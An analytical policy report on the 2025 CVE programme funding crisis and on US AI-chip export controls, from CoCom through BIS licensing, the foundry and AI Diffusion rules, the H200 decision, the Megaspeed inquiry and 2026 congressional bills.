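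On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE list would expire the next day with no renewal in place. The website would stay up, but MITRE would add no new entries (KrebsOnSecurity, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). After a day of alarm in the industry, CISA extended the contract that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). It used an option already in the $57.8 million contract, which kept the programme running for 11 months, to 16 March 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*, 2025).

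There is no sign that anyone in Washington wanted something from MITRE. CISA was undergoing deep funding and staff cuts, and Pete Allor, a member of the CVE board, says the programme had always competed for leftover money in the agency's budget. A funder can evidently endanger a holder through inattention as well as malice, and the holder's users have to prepare for both.

On 16 April a board member announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over MITRE's work. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* also reports that Luxembourg's computer-incident centre had launched GCVE, a decentralised numbering scheme. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a European database of flaws in May. A private firm, VulnCheck, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped.

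CISA responded in September 2025 with *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, in which Andersen wrote that the programme was CISA's to lead and warned against privatising it or giving it to another steward. He called CISA a "neutral steward" and, a few paragraphs later, the list a "national asset". A foreign government might find those two descriptions hard to reconcile.

The CVE programme's funding has since become more secure, but the arrangement is no more open. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and the programme apparently now has a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The sum and the terms are secret. MITRE has refused to show the contract even to the CVE board, which mostly gives advice while MITRE makes the final decisions. The CVE Foundation is reconsidering its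 plans, and Allor, one of its co-founders, now thinks steering the existing programme may be easier than replacing it.

ENISA chose to gain influence within the CVE programme. In November 2025 it became a "root", a body that recruits and supervises numbering authorities. By August 2026 it had 20, including 8 that had moved from MITRE, according to ENISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026) reports that it also hopes to join the programme's top tier in 2026 or early 2027. That would leave Europe with trained staff and working relationships if it ever had to run its own programme. Some Europeans reportedly want the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of a CVE number. This change would matter more than any new database because it would give manufacturers a legal reason to switch at the same time.

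Two US House members proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would replace the contract with a statute. runZero (2026) published an analysis by Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member. CISA would replace MITRE as the operating authority, and a board of at most 15 members would replace the current board of 24. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members but could remove them only for cause. Appropriated money would no longer lapse at the end of a fiscal year, and the programme could accept foreign contributions.

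Beardsley would welcome a board with real authority, but fears that explicit US control would push other countries to set up their own numbering systems. On 30 June 2026 the House rejected the terms for debating the defence bill, so it did not vote on the amendment then. CISA officials warned against rules that could limit the programme's ability to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

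CISA has meanwhile published its own plan to change how the programme is governed and handles data. The main reason is the volume of new entries, according to O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*. AI tools are finding flaws so quickly that the list had gained more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast for the year. That workload makes MITRE's experience more valuable and the programme more expensive for its only sponsor.

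The pressure on the CVE list came through the contract that funded it. MITRE kept the work, the final say and the trademark, which it still claims on its *Contacting the CVE Program* page. It lost some of its numbering authorities to ENISA, and people could no longer assume that nobody needed a second list. MITRE owns the CVE trademark itself, whereas a trust holds IANA's, so the CVE Foundation could have copied every record but not the name.

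Foreign agencies and private firms could prepare alternatives within days because the CVE list is public. They could not do the same for a chip registry without a deposited copy of its records, because most of them would be confidential.

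## 1949 to January 2025: chip export licences, held by states and applied by companies

Governments have run export licensing themselves since 1949, whereas ICANN, SWIFT and MITRE ran chokepoints under outside pressure from governments. Companies took on more of the work around licensing, and by January 2025 the United States relied on chip designers, factories and data-centre owners for many of the facts behind its licensing decisions, although those companies made money from the sales they were supposed to check.

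### CoCom's veto and what replaced it

The modern American system of export controls dates from the Export Control Act of 1949. That year the United States and its allies also founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which decided what its members should not sell to communist countries. CoCom met in Paris, published almost nothing and was not based on a treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, doubted that the founders had ever put their agreement in writing.

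CoCom kept a list of arms, a list of nuclear goods, and an industrial list of civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the Soviet Union had to ask its own government to request a one-off exception. Members met weekly to consider these requests, and any member could block a request by objecting. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls this a de facto veto and notes that the United States used it most.

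In 1977 CoCom rejected 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The low rejection rate may understate the veto's effect, since companies probably did not submit requests they expected CoCom to reject. Delay could also have the same effect as a refusal. CoCom aimed to decide within 18 days, but the American review often took far longer, and some foreign officials and businessmen suspected the United States of stalling their sales to help American companies.

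A member could ignore a veto without breaking any law, but members did so only about twelve times in CoCom's first 30 years. At first they needed American aid, which came to almost $6.3 billion for Western Europe in 1949, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. The US had lost that leverage by the late 1970s, but the members stayed, partly because a common list gave them an excuse to refuse sales. Japan, for example, could point to it if China pressed for ships or machinery with military uses. A government might value an international chip registry for the same reason.

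CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia, according to its own history. Members agree on common control lists, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure* reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the applications to sell machine tools to Chinese customers, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The magazine writes for an industry that wanted looser American rules, but it is right that once nobody had a veto, an American refusal often just gave the sale to a European company.

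After 1994, Washington had two ways to stop a foreign sale, and it used both for chips. It could persuade the other government, or it could extend American law to the foreign product.

### How the United States decides a licence

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. According to JD Supra's *Export Control Reform 2.0*, it restored a permanent statutory basis for licensing after presidents had kept the system going by executive order for nearly 20 years. The act gives the president broad authority over civilian goods with military uses, and BIS exercises most of that authority.

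An exporter applies to BIS, which has nine days to check the application and, unless it can settle the matter itself, send it to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. One that recommends refusal must cite a legal basis, and one that sends no answer counts as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the case goes up a ladder:

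- The Operating Committee hears all four agencies. Its chair, a Commerce Department civil servant, decides most cases alone.
- An agency that loses can appeal within five days to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where political appointees from the same agencies decide by majority vote.
- The next appeal is to a review board chaired by the commerce secretary, and the last is to the president.

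BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* allows 90 days for an application to be settled or reach the president. This limit excludes time officials spend investigating a buyer or waiting for another government's assurances, so a licence can take much longer.

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, reported in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1 percent of licence applications reached her committee. Of those, 5 to 10 percent went to a higher level, which is at most about one application in a thousand. She defended the system against members of Congress who thought it routinely ignored the Defense Department, saying that most of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations and that the rest overruled Defense only where the facts or the regulations did not support a refusal. Outsiders cannot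 easily check this, because the agencies keep their discussions secret and tell applicants little beyond the result.

Several agencies have to be persuaded, so one agency can't easily capture the process, but they all answer to the same president. Allies had a vote in CoCom but have none in this process, and neither do companies or independent bodies.

### The 2022 controls and chips made abroad

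On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The aim, as BIS restated it in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was to keep China from using AI to overtake the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

American export controls measure how powerful a chip is by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China, as do some slower chips with high performance for their area.

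TPP leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips, both of which affect how well a chip trains AI models. The 2022 rule did limit connection speed, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower connections. BIS found that these chips were nearly as good for training. In October 2023 it dropped the connection test and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, to stop Chinese companies from buying through them.

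The foreign direct product rule lets BIS regulate the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, to which American law would not normally apply. A chip made abroad falls under American jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself the product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, so a company in Taiwan may need Washington's permission to ship a chip to China, even if the chip has never entered the United States.

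BIS had already used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in August 2020. Kim estimates that this version brought tens of billions of dollars' worth of foreign-made goods under American control. The 2022 rule took the same approach to AI chips for China, and BIS widened it in January 2025 to cover chips going anywhere in the world.

The foreign direct product rule restored some of the power to block other countries' sales that Washington lost when CoCom closed, on terms that suited it better. France could also block American sales in CoCom, but it has no say under the rule. Washington's power lasts only as long as foreign factories need American tools, and each use of the rule gives those factories, and above all their Chinese competitors, another reason to find replacements.

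### The Netherlands takes over ASML's licences

Chipmaking machines were harder for Washington to control on its own, because ASML is Dutch. ASML needed a licence from the Dutch government to export its extreme ultraviolet machines, and in 2018 it received one for a sale to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had lobbied against the sale for months and had shown the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence assessment of the consequences. The licence expired in 2019 and the government did not renew it.

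ASML could still sell China its older type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light, and a factory can make fairly advanced chips on the better models by adding extra steps. The October 2022 rule stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's advanced factories, so the US government had a commercial as well as a military reason to want similar limits on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. The Netherlands required export licences for the newer deep ultraviolet machines from 1 September 2023, and by the start of 2024 it had partly revoked a licence.

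In October 2023 the United States went further than the Dutch had and claimed jurisdiction over two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced chip factory in China. ASML now needed Washington's permission to ship such a machine from the Netherlands, even though it was Dutch. The American claim did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list.

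On 6 September 2024 the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that the Netherlands would license both models itself from the following day. ASML said it would again seek licences from the Dutch government instead of the American one, and that it expected no effect on its earnings. When BIS wrote new rules for foreign chipmaking machines that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan.

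The Dutch government had recovered the power to decide, but only by controlling the machines that Washington wanted controlled. It could in principle approve a sale that BIS would have refused, but if it did so often, Washington could withdraw the exemption. The change still had some value for the Dutch government, because a Dutch minister answers to parliament for each licence. A later American administration would also have to argue with an allied government before tightening the rules for ASML, instead of just refusing the company's applications.

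### What companies were told to check

A licensing officer sees an application, a purchase order and whatever intelligence the government has on the buyer, but the seller has met the buyer. American rules have therefore long required exporters to look for "red flags", signs that a buyer may be hiding something. An exporter who sees one must investigate and, if the doubt remains, should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

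In October 2023 BIS issued a red flag for foundries, companies such as TSMC that make chips to other companies' designs. If a design had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory, the foundry was to suspect that it was for a restricted AI chip, whatever the customer said.

Data-centre owners took on another part of the work in October 2024, when BIS opened its "validated end user" programme to them. An owner that passed a single review could receive chips for approved sites without a new licence for each shipment. BIS revised the programme in January 2025 and set out the owners' duties (BIS 2025). Owners had to report twice a year how many chips of each type they held at each facility, keep records for five years, admit BIS inspectors, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm their security every year.

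Some owners also had to explain how they would prove that their chips had not left the country. The regulation suggests measuring how quickly the chips respond to signals from nearby secure servers. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick response limits how far away the chip can be. Together, the reports would have given BIS something close to a chip registry for the approved data centres, although they would have counted chips by type instead of tracking each one.

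### The foundry rule

A customer could avoid the 50-billion-transistor flag by ordering a chip with slightly fewer transistors and having another company package it into a product that exceeded the limit. Packaging companies cut, test and assemble the chips that foundries make, and a foundry that does not control this stage may never see the finished product. BIS also noted that a contract could forbid the foundry to analyse its customer's design file, and that even with the file it was hard to tell how fast the chip would be.

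In October 2024, researchers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by TSMC, which was not supposed to supply Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order reportedly matched the chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

In the same week BIS issued the foundry rule, which made foundries presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless a trusted company vouched for it. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Tesla, and foundries could accept these companies' descriptions of their own chips. It also named 24 approved packagers, which could vouch for the number of transistors in a finished product. A committee of government agencies decides who joins either list, and according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations,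 an agency that loses a vote has the same right of appeal, up to the president.

Smaller designers could temporarily count as "authorized". A company qualified if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent in China or another embargoed country, and agreed to give the foundry information about itself. The foundry had to report this information to BIS every quarter, along with the products and quantities it sold. It also had to fill in a form about the customer, with questions such as whether anybody seemed to be overpaying or whether a freight company was listed as the final destination. From April 2026 a designer would also have to apply for full approval, and its temporary status would end 180 days after it applied.

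### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

A few days before the foundry rule, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much larger one. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there with little more than a certificate. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS would refuse their applications by default. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Poland and Portugal, although both belong to NATO and the European Union.

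Each country in the middle tier had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that equals 50,000 chips, the figure in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* makes the same conversion. The cap would have covered only 25,000 chips that were twice as fast. BIS would normally approve licences below the cap and refuse them above it. A government that gave Washington assurances about security and export controls could have its cap doubled.

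| Recipient in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer in one year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government gave assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

The last row of the table comes from the validated data-centre programme, which the rule split in two. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies from the top tier could apply for "universal" status and companies from the middle tier for "national" status. A company with universal status could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and 25 percent in all of them together. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United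 States. A company with national status needed separate approval for each country, and its government needed an arrangement with the US government.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips sent to approved companies did not count against a country's cap. One such company could therefore install more than six times as many chips in a country as all the unapproved buyers there combined. The caps pushed middle-tier countries towards companies that accepted American inspection, and most of the largest cloud companies that could qualify for universal status were American.

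BIS held the record, rule and gate roles under this system. It planned to publish a running total for each country on its website, but the totals would have counted the chips it had licensed for that country, even if they ended up elsewhere. They would also have missed small purchases made without a licence, for which buyers certified that they had stayed below the annual limit. A smuggler could have set up several buyers, each well below the limit, and BIS would have had to find out for itself that they had the same owner.

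Most of this never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026 but kept its worldwide claim over foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Sellers who check their own customers

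BIS had good practical reasons to make foundries do the reporting. The few foundries able to make these chips serve many more designers and packagers, so a handful of reports can cover most of the industry. A foundry also knows better than any official could which manufacturing process it used, and it can agree a transistor count with the packager. BIS chose those measures because somebody else could verify them, unlike a designer's claims about speed.

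A foundry loses an order whenever its suspicions about that order are justified. Bernabei and colleagues observe that AI companies have very different incentives from governments, and the same is true of their suppliers. Some companies on the 2025 lists were also vouching for their own business. TSMC was an approved packager, so it could attest to the transistor count of chips it had made and wanted to sell. Intel and IBM were on both lists.

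This may matter less than it seems for the largest companies. Engineers all over the world test Nvidia's chips and would soon expose a false statement about one. Nvidia would also lose far more by being removed from the list than it could gain by misdescribing one product. The risk is greater with small, unfamiliar designers, and the foundry rule was most lenient with them. Until April 2026, a designer in a qualifying country only had to promise to provide information.

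Competitors may be better watchdogs than suppliers because they gain from exposing a company that cheats, which a supplier usually gains from believing. West German and French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1970s that companies watched closely for rivals who might be evading CoCom's rules, purely to protect their own sales. The Office was not convinced that this always worked, and French officials complained that governments also blocked foreign sales until their own industries had caught up. Outside researchers found the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor by opening the product, after TSMC's own checks had failed to stop the order.

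Delegation therefore needs someone independent to check what the companies report. The validated data-centre programme had outside assessors for security, but BIS itself was to review the chip counts, and inspecting a data centre abroad can depend on the host government. If a government prevents a check on a buyer, BIS's licensing rules already require officials to take that into account when they decide the application. This works before a sale, when BIS can still refuse the licence, but it does not establish where the chips are after delivery.

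## January 2025 to December 2026: the contest inside and between governments over chip exports

Before 2025, US presidents had mostly left decisions on individual chip licences to BIS and the agencies that review its decisions. In 2025 and 2026, President Trump made the largest decisions about China himself. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a rule that BIS published under its own name, and Congress came close to giving itself a say over particular sales. The governments of China and the Netherlands also intervened in chip companies operating in their countries.

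### The H20 and H200 decisions

The AI Diffusion Rule was the first to be dropped, after industry and allied governments protested. BIS promised a replacement in May 2025 but did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, because some only restated older guidance.

The H20 came next, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall below the American limits so that it could keep selling to China. In April 2025 the administration said it would stop the sales, but a few months later it decided to allow them (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, had lobbied Trump in person for more access to the Chinese market. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chips sold in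 China under the new licences.

The legal basis for that payment was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee to process a licence application. The payment also had little to do with the purpose of licensing, since a chip is just as useful to China's military whether or not the seller pays 15 percent of the price.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25 percent. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times the H20's, and faster memory. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for export controls to push customers towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Huawei's rise in China during 2026 gives his argument some support. But Chinese companies' share of the world's AI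 compute had been falling before the H200 decision, which suggests that the controls were also working as intended.

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation five weeks later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped presuming that they should refuse such sales to China and Macau and began to consider each application on its merits. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits that sit just above the H200 and AMD's MI325X. To qualify, an exporter has to certify several things:

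- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips meant for American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment before it leaves.

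The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the sale, and it picks the sample of chips it tests. This is stricter than the foundry rule of January 2025, which let companies vouch for products they were selling. A laboratory can measure how powerful a chip is but cannot tell where it will be in six months. For that, BIS relies mostly on the exporter's certificate and the buyer's promises. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security concluded that the certificates face "significant verification challenges", because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also found the policy ambiguous and hard to enforce.

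The new policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. If Nvidia sent an H200 to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes it, BIS would still presume that it should refuse a license. The chips therefore have to enter the United States first, where the laboratory can test them and the government can collect its 25 percent as a tariff on imports. Collecting the money as a tariff may not settle the constitutional problem. According to Mollman (2026), in *Nvidia scandal deals blow to Trump's tariff strategy*, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, have opened an investigation into whether the government's share is an "unconstitutional export tax".

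Khawam puts the cap for China at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice what he says China's own factories were expected to make in 2026. BIS did not have to ask for public comments before allowing these exports, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts its rules from that requirement. Congress did not vote on them. Because the rules can change this quickly, a president can loosen a control before opponents can organise, just as BIS can tighten one before smugglers can react.

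In early March 2026, news agencies described a Commerce Department draft that would have again required licences for AI chips worldwide. Small orders would have gone through a simple review, while governments that wanted to host the largest clusters would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI. The department withdrew the draft about a week later. The United States still had a published policy for selling H200s to China, but its rule for most other countries had been repealed in name only and had no replacement.

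### Megaspeed and the blacklist

Licensing works only if officials know who is buying. The Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, names foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. Officials can add a company if they have reasonable cause to believe it acts against US security or foreign policy, which is much easier than proving a crime.

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company and a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. US investigators suspect that it passed some of them to China. It denies wrongdoing, and the US authorities had announced no charges by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

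According to the two departments' joint statement, published by the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

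Commerce had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List by 17 November 2026, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news article. By then Nvidia had refused to supply the suspected smuggler for seventeen months, but the US government had not told anyone else to do the same. A company's own list binds only that company, so Megaspeed could still have sought chips from resellers or Nvidia's competitors.

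Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce. He told CNBC on 13 November that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen". (War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, and USTR is the US trade representative.) AFP's *Political fallout widens in Nvidia spy scandal* (2026) called this a rare case of one cabinet department rebuking another.

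Bessent's description is only partly right legally. A committee decides on additions to the Entity List by majority vote. Commerce chairs it, State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The trade representative has no seat. If the Treasury took part, the three voting departments on Bessent's list (the Treasury, State and Defense) would have had three of the five votes. If it did not, State and Defense had two of four. Bessent did not say whether anyone had called a vote. Commerce may have controlled the decision simply because it chairs the committee, since a chair who does not want a decision can often avoid holding a vote.

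The delay extended beyond Megaspeed. Reuters found that Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Washington and Beijing agreed to a trade truce at the end of that month, and the administration may have held back new listings to protect it.

A more serious accusation concerns Nvidia's contact with the investigators. *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's top lawyer wrote to the investigators in August 2025 and claimed to have permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The investigators declined to meet. The *Times* also reported that Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book", and that Commerce later paused its work on the case at the Justice Department's request. Commerce officials deny that anyone senior told investigators to share information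 with Nvidia or interfered in the case.

These allegations do not prove that Commerce protected Megaspeed. Prosecutors sometimes ask regulators to delay action so that a parallel inquiry does not damage a criminal case. But that is a weak reason for keeping Megaspeed off the Entity List, because the company had known it was under investigation since the inspectors arrived in June 2025.

In their joint statement, the departments defended their wider record, saying that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six other investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, and that Commerce's penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. They did not explain why there had been no blacklisting. Singapore's government complains that it asked the United States for help with the case in September 2025 and received little.

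A chip registry might have shown earlier that chips sold to Megaspeed were no longer in its data centres, but perhaps it would not have improved the outcome much. Commerce already suspected in 2024 that the chips had been moved, and it still did not reach a decision afterwards.

### The November 2026 rule

Two days after Bessent's interview, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that it said was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy (BIS 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

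The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS will still process the licences and enforce the conditions, so it keeps the gate and record roles, but other parts of the government have taken over the rule role at least once. This required no change in the law. The people who decide what a rule says can be outside the agency that has the legal power to issue it, and outsiders know that this happened here only because BIS chose to publicise it.

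The rule's main target is rented computing power. A Chinese company that cannot import an H100 can rent one in a Malaysian data centre and train its model over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this the path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy the chips. It is hard for BIS to stop, because the Export Control Reform Act was written for goods that cross borders or change hands. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an IAPS brief on a bill that would close this gap, says existing controls do not clearly cover chips rented through the cloud. The House has passed versions of the bill twice. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service.

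The Treasury and the National Security Council restricted the hardware without waiting for the bill. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Data centres that share workloads over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's workload across several sites.

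A licence may also become necessary after delivery, for example if a data centre that served local banks starts renting its chips to a Chinese AI company. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat applies to chips they have not yet bought, which suggests the drafters were unsure of their power over the chips already there. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals significant but contestable. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media, which should spare the ordinary business of some of the largest Chinese internet companies.

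The second part restores licensing for a group of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions monthly. BIS will therefore receive a record of the chips that American companies install in these five countries, but not of where those chips go afterwards. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, as the Diffusion Rule did.

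The rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to clear chips from designers that BIS has not approved. It includes a warning to governments that tolerate evasion to expect import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. The five countries had no vote on these measures, but they can submit comments until 19 January 2027, as anyone can.

### Congress asks for a say

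Presidents control exports under a law Congress wrote, and in 2025 members of both parties began trying to take back some of that power. Their first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed it as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text in December 2025 after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

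Its successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, copies the law on arms sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect. That version would require the Commerce Department to notify two congressional committees before licensing H200-class chips for China, Russia and a few other countries. Congress could then stop the sale by joint resolution.

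That power is weaker than it looks, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales since 1976, none of which blocked a sale. Congress has more influence earlier, when the State Department shows proposed arms sales to senior committee members in confidence. If one of them places a "hold", the department generally does not go ahead with the formal notification. The January version did not require Commerce to follow the same practice for chips. If Commerce did so anyway, one senator could delay a sale by objecting, much as a single member government could in CoCom.

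The bill changed considerably before it reached the defence package. The table compares the version Khawam describes with the one in Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

| Subject | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and other chips more powerful than the H200 | Commerce must refuse every licence, without exceptions | No sales for at least 18 months |
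| H200-class chips | Commerce gives 30 days' notice (60 in the summer recess) and Congress may block the licence | Congress has 30 days to block the licence |
| Computing power rented abroad | Trusted American cloud companies escape some licensing when they build in most countries | New limits on Chinese companies' remote access |

The January version would also have cancelled all existing licences for these chips and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China. It would then have fixed its technical limits for at least two years, which Khawam reckoned would cover most of the rest of Trump's term. If the 18-month ban becomes law in December 2026, it could end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office.

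Opponents said the bill took foreign policy away from the president. When a social media post described it as an attack on presidential authority, Sacks replied, "Correct." Around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms within two days, two of them with the same typo. Mast accused Huang of using "paid minions", but nobody has shown who paid for the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it. Cosponsor John Moolenaar answered the constitutional objection in the Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026), arguing that Congress has a responsibility to keep these chips from strengthening China's military.

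Moolenaar's side has the stronger legal argument. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president controls chip exports only because Congress delegated that power. In a defence law for 1999, Congress took control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department and gave it to the State Department, because members thought Commerce had been too generous to China. A president could still contest particular provisions, but anyone who controls a chokepoint under a statute keeps that control only as long as the legislature agrees.

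The second measure, the Chip Security Act, comes closest to creating a chip registry. As Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have location verification within six months. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. Under the version for the defence bill, the department would choose whether to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring could mean little more than a regular count by the chips' owners.

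On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they were outside the United States. The software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia could therefore end up holding the most detailed list of its own chips, which BIS would be entitled to inspect. This system would be quick to set up but would not cover other companies' chips, such as Google's.

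The MATCH Act, the third measure, would restrict which chipmaking machines ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron can sell to China, and how they can service machines already there. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. The Dutch government regained the power to license two of ASML's older machines in 2024 by adopting the controls Washington wanted. Under the act, it would face the same choice again, with a deadline in American law. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, so this time the Dutch have revenue at stake as well as a principle.

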